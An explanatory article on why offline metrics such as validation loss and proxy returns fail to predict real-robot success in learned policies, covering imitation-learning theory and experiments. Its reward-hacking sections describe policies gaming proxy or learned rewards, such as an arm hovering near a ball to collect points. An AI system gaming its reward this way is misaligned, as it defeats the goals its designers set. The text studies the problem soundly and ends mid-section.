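# The gap between training metrics and task success in learned robot policies

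## What training measures and what counts as success

A learned robot policy is a program that maps what a robot senses, usually camera images and joint positions, to what it does next. Engineers train it by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until a training metric improves, then put the network on a robot and watch whether it does the job. A policy can score well on the metric and still do the job badly. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared several policies on one small arm, and the policy with the lowest error completed its task in 3 of 110 attempts.

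The task was among the simplest in robot manipulation. A cheap six-jointed arm, the SO-101, had to pick up a green ball from a board that also held two red balls as distractors, then drop it in a basket. One camera viewed the board from the front and another was mounted on the arm's wrist. Cowling trained the policy on recordings of a person doing the task rather than by trial and error with a reward, the other main method.

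### Learning from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's observation. For the ball task, a person steered the arm remotely through 225 demonstrations of about 18 seconds each, while software recorded the images, joint positions and commands 30 times a second. For each recorded frame, the network predicts what the person did next from the images and joint positions. The policies in Cowling's study predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes before the policy predicts again.

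The training loss measures how wrong those predictions are on the training frames. A large network can lower it by memorising those frames, so researchers also compute the validation loss, which is the loss on demonstrations they kept out of training (25 of the 225 here). In supervised learning generally, the validation loss is the standard guide for choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training.

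What "wrong" means depends on the kind of policy. ACT, short for Action Chunking with Transformers, has the most literal loss: the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions. Diffusion Policy works differently. Its training procedure takes a demonstrated chunk $a$, corrupts it with random noise $\varepsilon$, and has the network estimate that noise from the corrupted chunk $a_t$ and the observation $o$:

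$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(a_t,t,o)\rVert^2,\qquad a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the level of corruption, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean chunk) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). SmolVLA and π0.5, two policies that start from pretrained models, use a closely related method called flow matching. It blends the chunk and the noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction back to the clean chunk, $a-\varepsilon$.

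Neither of these losses compares the action the robot would take with the action the person took. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps, and only the final result moves the arm. The loss instead averages the network's error on single denoising steps across all noise levels. The loss and the error of the final action can therefore move in opposite directions. In Cowling's runs, the validation loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of their output actions fell by up to 29%.

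To put all the policies on one scale, Cowling ran each of them as it runs on the robot and computed the action error of what came out:

$$\text{action error}=\operatorname*{mean}_{f,\,k,\,j}\ \bigl|\hat a_{f,k,j}-a_{f,k,j}\bigr|$$

Here $\hat a$ is the policy's action and $a$ is the person's. The average is over every recorded frame $f$, joint $j$, and step $k$ from 1 to $H$, the number of steps the robot executes before predicting again. Even on this scale, policies are not quite comparable, because $H$ differs between them and predictions get worse the further ahead they reach.

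| Policy | What the training loss compares | Steps in the action error ($H$) |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | predicted actions with demonstrated actions | 100 |
| Diffusion Policy | predicted noise with the noise added to a demonstrated chunk | 24 |
| SmolVLA | predicted direction back to the clean chunk with the true direction | 50 |
| π0.5 | same as SmolVLA | 50 |

At 30 frames a second, ACT's error covers 3.3 seconds of movement and Diffusion Policy's covers 0.8 seconds, which accounts for some of the difference between their scores.

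### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning can train a policy without demonstrations. The policy acts, often in a simulator because real arms are slow and can break, and a program computes a reward at each step. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. For the ball task, the reward might grow as the gripper nears the ball and jump when the ball lands in the basket. The total over one attempt is the return, $G=\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, which is 1 or slightly less, sets how much later rewards count. The reward used in training is called a proxy reward because it is a computed stand-in for what the designer wants, which is the ball in the basket.

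A training log for reinforcement learning also records measures of the optimisation itself, such as entropy and value loss. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It is high while the arm moves almost at random and low once the arm has settled on a motion, whether right or wrong. Value loss measures the error in the return forecast by a second network, the critic. The return is easy to forecast when the arm always fails, so value loss can stay near zero until the arm starts to succeed, and then jump.

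Policy loss is the easiest to misread, because it looks like the loss in behaviour cloning. A common form, leaving out some safeguards, is

$$L_{\text{policy}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\hat A_t\right]$$

The advantage $\hat A_t$ is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. The weight $w_t$ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Lowering this loss makes better-than-predicted actions more likely. But the critic's predictions change along with the policy, and so do the data, because each updated policy collects a new batch. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to average zero. The loss at the start of every update, when all the weights equal 1, is then zero regardless of how often the arm gets the ball into the basket. A falling policy loss therefore shows that the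 optimiser is making progress on the current batch, but it doesn't measure how well the arm performs.

Return is a better metric than validation loss because it comes from running the policy. But it measures performance under the proxy reward, and a higher reward may not mean more balls in the basket.

### Rollouts and success criteria

A rollout is one run of the policy on a robot or in a simulator, from a starting situation to success, failure or time-out. It is a closed-loop test because the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. If the arm drifts a centimetre to the left, the next wrist-camera image is taken from a centimetre to the left, perhaps from a position no demonstrator visited. Small errors can compound this way. Scoring the same policy on recorded frames is an open-loop test because, whatever the policy predicts, the next frame is the one the demonstrator saw.

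The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completed the task under a stated criterion. Cowling started the arm from a rest pose, set the ball at one of ten standard placements, allowed 30 seconds, and gave each rollout one label: success, never started, never located the ball, grip failed, or another failure. Even with these simple labels, a check against the camera recordings changed 27 of the 1,340 assigned. Other tasks need numerical criteria. In the simulated chores of Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), making pour-over coffee counts as a success if at least 150 ml of water goes through the dripper and at most 5% spills.

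Many benchmarks also give partial credit, so a policy can earn points without completing the task. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real and simulated manipulation tasks, reports both the average score and the success rate. When filling a pen holder with a real arm, π0.5 averaged 28 out of 100 and succeeded in none of its ten rollouts.

### Reading a rank correlation

Studies of the gap usually take a set of policies, score each one cheaply, measure each one's success rate, and then check whether the two numbers put the policies in the same order. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, rho. With $n$ policies, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, both counted from the lowest value up,

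$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Five invented policies for the ball arm have action errors of 6.0, 5.5, 5.2, 5.0 and 4.8, and succeed in 2, 5, 4, 7 and 9 of ten rollouts, respectively. The squared rank differences add up to 38, so rho is 1 − 228/120, or −0.9. This is a good result, because lower error should go with more success. A useful score gives a *negative* rho when it is an error or a loss, and a positive rho when it is a return or anything else where higher is better. A rho near 0 means the score does not help to order the policies. A strong rho with the wrong sign is worse, since anyone who picks the best-scoring policy tends to pick a bad one. Cowling's comparison across five model lines had a rho of +0.90.

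Rho ignores the size of differences, so a lead of 39% over 38% counts as much as a lead of 95% over 5%. It is also unreliable in small sets, since five policies in random order give a rho of at least 0.9 or at most -0.9 about one time in twelve. A third factor can produce a strong rho too. If some policies trained on 12 demonstrations and others on 200, the extra data will probably lower the error and raise the success rate together. That correlation across the whole set may not help anyone choose between two policies trained on the same data.

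### Why the numbers come apart

Action error is a poor proxy for task success. It weights every frame alike, but the gripper might spend only one second out of 18 closing on a ball 29 mm across. A policy that copies the rest of the motion but closes the gripper a ball's width too soon will have a low average error and still miss the ball. A sensible policy can also score badly. If the demonstrator went left around a red ball but could have gone either way, a policy that goes right gets a large error for a good movement. The most common failure Cowling saw was an arm that never left its rest pose, which recorded demonstrations cannot expose because the demonstrator always moved.

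**Reward misspecification means that the reward favours the wrong behaviour.** Suppose the designer gives 1 point for every second the gripper is close to the ball and 10 points for a ball in the basket, which ends the attempt. An arm that reaches the ball at second 5 and delivers it at second 15 collects 10 + 10 = 20 points. If it instead hovers near the ball until the 30-second limit, it collects 25. Training that works properly will find the hovering behaviour, so the return will rise while the basket stays empty, and better optimisation will make this worse.

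**The tests miss situations that matter.** A success rate can be accurate for the rollouts tested but misleading about how the robot will perform in use. Cowling recorded the demonstrations under roughly 500 lux of light and ran the main tests at 117 to 394 lux. One set of Diffusion Policy checkpoints got the arm moving in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light but in only 2 of 50 in the dim room. A lab that tested only in bright light would have missed this drop.

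These categories overlap somewhat. The motionless arm fits best under poor proxies, because a single ordinary rollout reveals the failure, whereas a gap in the tests stays hidden until somebody changes them. It could also be called a coverage problem, since the recorded frames lack the situation in which the arm fails.

Too few trials and changes in the hardware can also make a policy look better or worse than it is. Cowling estimates that a success rate from ten rollouts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so scores of 6 out of 10 and 8 out of 10 may well come from the same policy. A worn gripper pad or a loose joint can sharply lower the success rate even when the policy hasn't changed, and smaller shifts happen without anyone noticing. For example, the front camera moved by about 5 mm relative to the board between the earlier and later batches of Cowling's recordings.

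### Robot performance in late 2026

Robots still fail at most of the hardest tasks that researchers set them, though the results now change by the month. When Chen and colleagues froze the RoboDojo results on July 3, 2026, the best of ten policies on real robots, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its rollouts, while people operating the same arms succeeded every time. In simulation, the best policy succeeded in 8.8% and expert operators in 76%. By October 9, a newer model from the company ROBOTERA (2026) ranked first. General language models, which can control a robot by writing and running code, have since overtaken dedicated robot policies in some rankings. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top two places in the index used in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), but on RoboDojo-RC's real robots the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest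 tasks, taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115 per completed task. In Artificial Analysis' tests with a simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and had a perfect score on the toy piano, but no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Success rates can be much higher on a narrower set of tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that programs a research team developed with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 92% of 240 trials across eight tasks on a real two-armed robot. The model was not used during the trials.

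## What can be proved about low error and failed tasks

A robot must get a long series of decisions right to finish a task, so small error rates compound. Suppose a task takes 50 decisions, each with an independent 2% chance of a fatal mistake. The robot succeeds with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. Halving the error rate to 1% raises the success rate to 61%, and reaching 95% requires an error rate of about 0.1%.

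This arithmetic assumes that every mistake is fatal and that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. In practice, a policy can sometimes recover from a clumsy grasp, but once the arm has drifted off course, the policy will probably make more mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error, and most of the theory of imitation learning is about it.

### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a small error rate on the demonstrator's states can cost an amount that grows with the square of the task's length. Take a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. Held-out demonstrations can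 measure this error rate. If $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square takes four steps to derive:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the demonstrator would do, so it meets the same situations. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for its error rate at step $t$ in those situations. These rates average to $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
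2. The first mistake therefore comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$.
3. After it, the policy may face situations that no demonstration contains, and $\varepsilon$ carries no information about those. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$.
4. The extra cost is then at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t\,T = T\varepsilon\cdot T = T^2\varepsilon$.

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 2.5 on a 50-step task and 250 on a 500-step task. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, these limits would be 0.05 and 0.5.

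Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems are this bad. For example, a demonstration in Cowling's ball task has about 540 frames. A policy could copy 539 of them perfectly and get only the first one wrong, by commanding the arm to stay where it is. Its error rate would be under 0.2%. On the robot, the arm would stay at rest, the cameras would return the same image, and the policy, if deterministic, would repeat the same command until time ran out. Cowling's most common failure, in which the arm never left its rest pose, looks a lot like this, though it could have other causes.

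Many robot tasks are scored once, as a success or a failure, so the total loss for a rollout is at most 1. The same argument then gives a bound of $T\varepsilon$ instead of $T^2\varepsilon$. With 50 decisions and a 2% error rate, the bound is 1, which doesn't rule out a policy that always fails.

### DAgger and recoverable mistakes

The damage happens at step 3, where the policy reaches situations that the demonstrations lack. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data in those situations. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then runs that policy, records the situations it reaches, and has the demonstrator supply the right action for each. It adds these corrections to the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything. After $N$ rounds, the algorithm returns whichever policy does best on validation data. Ross and colleagues tested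 it on a kart-racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where it beat earlier methods.

With enough data in each round, and with $N$ growing roughly in proportion to $uT$, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could reach on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a remainder that does not grow with $T$. Whether there is an improvement depends on $u$, the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately.

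Suppose a person could steer the arm back on course within three steps of any mistake, so that $u=3$. With $T=500$ and an error rate of 0.1%, the main term is 1.5, compared with 250 under plain behaviour cloning. But if a mistake can knock the ball off the table for good, $u$ is about as large as $T$, and the main term again grows with $T^2$. For tasks scored only as success or failure, $u$ is the drop in the chance of success that one mistake causes. If each mistake lowers that chance by at most 10 percentage points, then a 2% error rate over 50 decisions lowers it by at most 10 points.

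Getting the better bound has two drawbacks. The error $\varepsilon_N$ may well be larger than $\varepsilon$, because the policy has to learn what to do in many more situations. A person also has to say what they would have done in frames where they were not steering, which is awkward for an arm that needs 30 commands a second.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For over a decade, the square was the standard explanation for why behaviour cloning struggles on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under some assumptions the length drops out altogether. They assume that training minimises the log loss, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action. They also assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and that some policy in the class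 $\Pi$ under consideration matches the demonstrator exactly. If the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and $R$, and $J$ now stands for expected reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. With $R=1$ for success, 1,000 candidates, $\delta=5\%$ and 200 demonstrations, the success rate falls at most 42 points short of the demonstrator's. With 2,000 demonstrations, it falls at most 4 points short. $T$ does not appear, so these figures are the same for 50 steps and for 5,000. (A real network has far too many possible settings for this kind of counting to be useful, and the proofs for infinite classes use subtler measures of complexity.)

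The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The chance that the policy and the demonstrator would choose different actions at least once in a run is the same whichever of them controls the robot, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The shift from the demonstrator's situations to the policy's, which caused the problem, therefore doesn't affect this chance. Under log loss, each demonstration counts as one observation of a complete run, so the chance of any disagreement shrinks like $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, however long the run is.

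This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound because Foster and colleagues start from a given number of demonstrations, not a given error rate per step. Ross and Bagnell's bound can't be improved when the error rate is the starting point. An engineer who has only a validation error is in that situation, so a low error still guarantees little on a long task.

If the robot can earn up to 1 point at every step, then $R=T$ and the shortfall can still grow in proportion to the task's length $T$. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in general, even one that queries the demonstrator during training as DAgger does. If the policy also uses separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ too, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to $T^2$ and DAgger has an advantage again. However, almost all modern policies share one network across steps. If the demonstrator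 varies, going left around the red ball one day and right the next, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

The assumption most likely to fail on a robot is that some candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly. A person may see the gripper from an angle that no camera covers, or bend their wrist in ways the robot arm can't. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that a learner that can't match the demonstrator has to make some mistakes, and that it can find out which ones are serious only by interacting with the environment.

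### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Robot actions are also continuous, which causes a more basic problem. Ross and Bagnell's analysis counts any difference from the demonstrator's action as a mistake, even if the policy outputs 31.41 degrees at a joint where a person commanded 31.40. By that measure nearly every action of every robot policy is wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data won't fix this. For a simple class of smooth functions, $n$ perfect examples can reduce the typical distance from the right answer to about $1/n$, but the chance of an exact match stays at zero. Foster and colleagues' guarantee has the same problem, because its measure of error amounts to exact matching when the demonstrator is deterministic.

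So the theory has to work with distances. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation can fail badly even in a system that control engineers call exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

Their proof uses two imaginary systems, here called A and B, that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and in the demonstrations that matter here $x_1$ is always zero. With one choice of numbers, both systems push the state off that line by $0.3x_2$ at each step, and the demonstrator's command cancels the push. A good imitator learns to cancel it too. What to do when $x_1$ is *not* zero never appears in the data. If the imitator's command there is $a\,x_1$, an error in $x_1$ develops as follows:

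$$\text{A: } x_1\to(1.2+a)\,x_1\qquad\qquad \text{B: } x_1\to(a-0.95)\,x_1$$

The error shrinks in system A only if $a$ lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system B only if $a$ lies between −0.05 and 1.95. No value works for both, and the recordings can't show which system the robot is in. With the best compromise, $a=-0.125$, the error grows by 7.5% per step in either system, so an error of 1 mm becomes 37 mm after 50 steps. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems, because the push that the imitator has learned to cancel helps keep system A stable.

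The full theorem embeds such a pair in a nonlinear problem, where a policy trained on $n$ demonstrations can reduce its error on the demonstrator's states to a small $\epsilon_n$. If the policy is smooth and any randomness in it is the same in every state, its error during an execution of $T$ steps can still be at least a constant times $1.05^T\epsilon_n$, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. This bound holds for every training method that uses only recorded data, whatever loss it minimises. $1.05^T$ is about 11 at 50 steps, 132 at 100 and 17,000 at 200.

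Simchowitz and colleagues also varied the assumptions:

| System | Policy | Demonstrations | Execution error compared with error on the demonstrator's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, with or without the demonstrator's corrections | Smooth, with the same noise everywhere | Narrow | Can grow like $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling |
| Same | Smooth on average, with noise that varies by situation | Narrow | Can grow like $1.05^T$, up to a lower ceiling |
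| Unstable without corrections | Any policy, including one with memory | Narrow | Can grow like $2^T$, up to a ceiling |
| Stable under the demonstrator's corrections | Smooth and deterministic | Spread over nearby states | Grows at most in proportion to $T$ |

The last row is encouraging for data collectors. If the demonstrations stray slightly from the intended path, for instance because small random disturbances are added while a person steers, the recordings also contain the corrections, and plain behaviour cloning is enough. But for an unstable system with narrow data, no choice of network or loss can help in the worst case.

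Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the stable problem from their proof. As training went on, plain behaviour cloning's validation loss fell, but its rollouts got worse. Random commands did better than every learned policy, since the system damps them out. Diffusion Policy did better than plain behaviour cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further, with no exponential growth in error. Neither method fits the theorem's definition of a simple policy, because Diffusion Policy's randomness varies with the situation and a chunked action depends on an earlier observation.

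Researchers usually justify these designs by saying that they can represent several ways of doing a task, but here they helped even though the demonstrator had only one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the impossibility result and studies chunking together with more varied demonstrations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that chunking helps mainly because the policy acts on an older observation, and less because it makes fewer separate decisions. The robot has had less time to drift when the older observation is taken, so that observation looks more like the training data. This explanation relies on smooth dynamics, which let the policy predict a good action for a moment it has not yet seen.

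### Noise from the optimiser

Even with plenty of data and a suitable network, training leaves some randomness in the policy. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) tried to make imitation as easy as possible. The demonstrator was a trained network that controlled Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and it supplied 1,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps each. Both the simulator and the demonstrator were deterministic, and some imitators were the same kind of network as the demonstrator. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward from rollouts swung up and down throughout training, sometimes sharply between one update and the next.

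The cause was the usual way of training neural networks, stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random sample of the data. The sampling makes the weights jitter. The jitter barely changes the predictions on recorded frames, but a rollout feeds each small change back into the next observation. Block and colleagues tested 278 variations of the set-up. Larger networks, different architectures and standard regularisation did not stop the swings, and neither did a fresh supply of demonstrations at every update. Larger samples and a learning rate that shrinks quickly both helped, at a considerable cost in computation. The cheapest remedy was to keep a running average of the weights and use that as the policy:

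$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma_t\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights after each update, $\tilde\theta$ for their average, and $\gamma_t$ for the newest weights' share of that average. Averaging reduced the swings in every set-up tested and never hurt performance.

Block and colleagues explain the effect with a toy problem in which the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ with an ideal value of $\mu$. The training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-\mu)^2$. The reward is nearly perfect while $\theta$ stays within some distance of $\mu$, and drops sharply beyond it. If that threshold is 0.10, a parameter that is off by 0.09 has a loss of 0.004, and one that is off by 0.11 has a loss of 0.006. These losses are hard to tell apart on a training plot, but the difference in reward is like that between a robot that walks and one that falls over. The noise moves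 the parameter back and forth across the threshold, while its average stays close to $\mu$.

Neighbouring checkpoints with almost the same validation loss can perform very differently, so choosing between them is partly a matter of luck. Researchers can average the policy's weights or change the offline score. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) changes the score by counting predictions less when they come after a large deviation.

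### Which proxy rewards are safe to optimise

Reinforcement learning avoids much of the trouble with unfamiliar situations, because the policy trains on the situations it reaches itself. The proofs about it mostly concern the reward. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$, the one that captures what the designer wants. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible one:

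$$\text{Regret}_R(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_R(\pi')-J_R(\pi)$$

Suppose the true reward is 1 if the ball is in the basket and 0 otherwise, and some policy can always deliver the ball. Then the arm that hovers beside the ball to collect points has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out this kind of failure in advance. They call a proxy reward hackable if some policy $\pi'$ has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another policy $\pi$. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and training that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return.

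Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the eight possible choices of rooms. Whether a proxy that ignores differences in value is hackable depends on the values. Giving 1 point per room is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3. With those last values, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 under the proxy and is worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen alone scores 1 and is worth 3.

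These cases are safe only if the robot doesn't choose at random. Suppose it can, under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 under the proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the attic on a random half of days, scores only 0.5 on average but has an average true value of 1.5, so the robot with the lower proxy score again does better.

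Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Outside those two cases, if a policy can be adjusted in every direction, some small change to it will raise the proxy return and lower the true return. The result still holds when only policies close to the best are considered, because some of them can also be adjusted in every direction.

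The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies. If the policies don't all behave the same way, there is always some unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without being useless. A lab that picks one of ten saved checkpoints by proxy return is choosing from such a list, so the choice might be safe even if further training on the same proxy would not be. But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy exists, not that the lab is using one.

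Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser standard, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under an existing base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true return lower than the base policy's. By this standard, an arm whose success rate falls from 40% to 30% has hacked its reward, while one that improves to 55% but picks up a bad habit has not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking for rewards repaired by its method.

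### Low error in a learned reward

Designers increasingly train a network to supply the reward and, as with any other network, check it by its average error on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) studies whether this check is enough. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) cites it for the conclusion that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

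To see why, suppose the ball task has three possible outcomes. A lab fits a reward model to recorded attempts at the task, and very few of these attempts end with a red ball in the basket.

| Outcome | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ball in the basket | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No ball in the basket | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red ball in the basket | 1% | 0 | 1.5 | 0.015 |

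The average error is low, at 0.015 on a scale where success is worth 1. But a policy that maximises the learned reward puts a red ball in the basket every time. It earns a learned reward of 1.5 per attempt but a true return of 0, so its regret is 1. If red balls made up only 0.1% of the data, the average error would fall to 0.0015, but the regret would still be 1.

The average error weights each outcome by how often it occurs in the data, and optimisation changes how often each outcome occurs. In this example it makes the red ball 100 times as common, so the average error grows from 0.015 to 1.5. A low enough average error on the data can still rule out this failure. To prefer the red ball to the green one, the learned reward must be wrong by a combined total of at least 1 on those two outcomes. If each makes up at least 1% of the data, that adds at least 0.01 to the average error, so any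 average error below 0.01 rules out the failure. This threshold is lower if either outcome is rarer, and the outcomes that matter most may not be in the data at all.

Limiting how far training can move the policy from its starting behaviour reduces the danger. Luo and colleagues used the formula for this kind of training to predict which failures would grow, and ran a test on a real robot.

### Distances between reward functions

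A learned reward can also have a high average error and still lead to the right policy. If it is 100 times the true reward everywhere, the error is very large, but the best policy is the same. The best policy also stays the same under potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a value to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount. In the discounted sum of rewards along any route, these additions cancel except for a term at each end. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure the distance between reward functions without counting such changes.

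The best known is EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first puts each reward into a standard form, which removes shaping and constant shifts and rescales the result to a standard size. It then takes half the root-mean-square difference between the two standard forms, so the distance runs from 0 to 1. The average is over a coverage distribution, a list of transitions and their frequencies that the user chooses. If $\pi_B^*$ is the best policy under the learned reward $R_B$, its regret under the true reward $R_A$ is at most

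$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

$K$ reflects how much more often certain transitions occur under the best policies than under the coverage distribution, like the factor of 100 for the red ball. $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward.

The guarantee holds, but it is loose. If rewards are plus or minus 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, returns lie between −100 and 100. With an EPIC distance of 0.05 and the most favourable value of $K$, which is 1, the bound on regret is 80. In a small world with 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, $K$ could be as high as 40,000. Guaranteeing a regret below 1 would then require a distance under about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$.

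*STARC* (2023) argues that EPIC is unsound as a guide to regret and gives no lower bound on worst-case regret. For example, suppose the coverage distribution includes impossible transitions, such as a ball jumping from the board to the basket on its own. Two rewards could agree on these transitions, with values of typical size 1,000, but give opposite rewards of size 1 for every possible transition. Rescaling makes their distance about 0.001, even though they favour opposite behaviour. The bound above still holds, because $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is 1,000, but it's too large to be informative. Conversely, two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions can be far apart and lead to no regret. The distances in *STARC* aim to bound worst-case regret from above and below, so that a small distance means it is low and a large distance means it is high.

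A regret bound applies to the environment it was computed for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The reward works perfectly in training, but the robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it. Training had no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced identical behaviour, and no test there could have distinguished the two. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot considers every possible true reward under which the written one would have been a good choice for the training environment, and plans cautiously wherever those rewards differ. In the paper's simulated grid world, the robot went around the lava.

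### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

None of these theorems shows how often low error and failure go together. An upper bound such as $T^2\varepsilon$ limits how badly a policy can do, and most robots may do far better. A lower bound such as $1.05^T$ shows that imitation does badly on at least one problem, which may look nothing like picking up a ball. An engineer applying either kind of bound to a particular robot arm would need to know how quickly disturbances fade, how much one mistake hurts performance, or how often the optimised policy will visit rare situations. These are hard to measure without running the policy, which the offline score was meant to avoid.

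The experiments that accompany the proofs had mixed results. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on the simulated walker that Block and colleagues used and on the Atari game *BeamRider*, and the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in either. Block and colleagues found milder swings on some other simulated bodies, including a humanoid with many more joints than the walker. They also report a colleague's separate checks, in which the effect was harmless for a simulated quadcopter but more serious for diffusion models that learned a pushing task.

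Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy reward will not necessarily cause hacking. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2022) that optimised faulty rewards in nine settings and found hacking in five. Pan and colleagues wrote those rewards by hand to study the problem, so five in nine is probably a poor estimate of how often hacking occurs with rewards that designers write in good faith.

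## Offline scores compared with rollouts of robot arms

Experiments can show how often low error and failure go together. Rollouts are cheap in simulation, so the early experiments used simulated arms.

### Choosing a checkpoint in simulation

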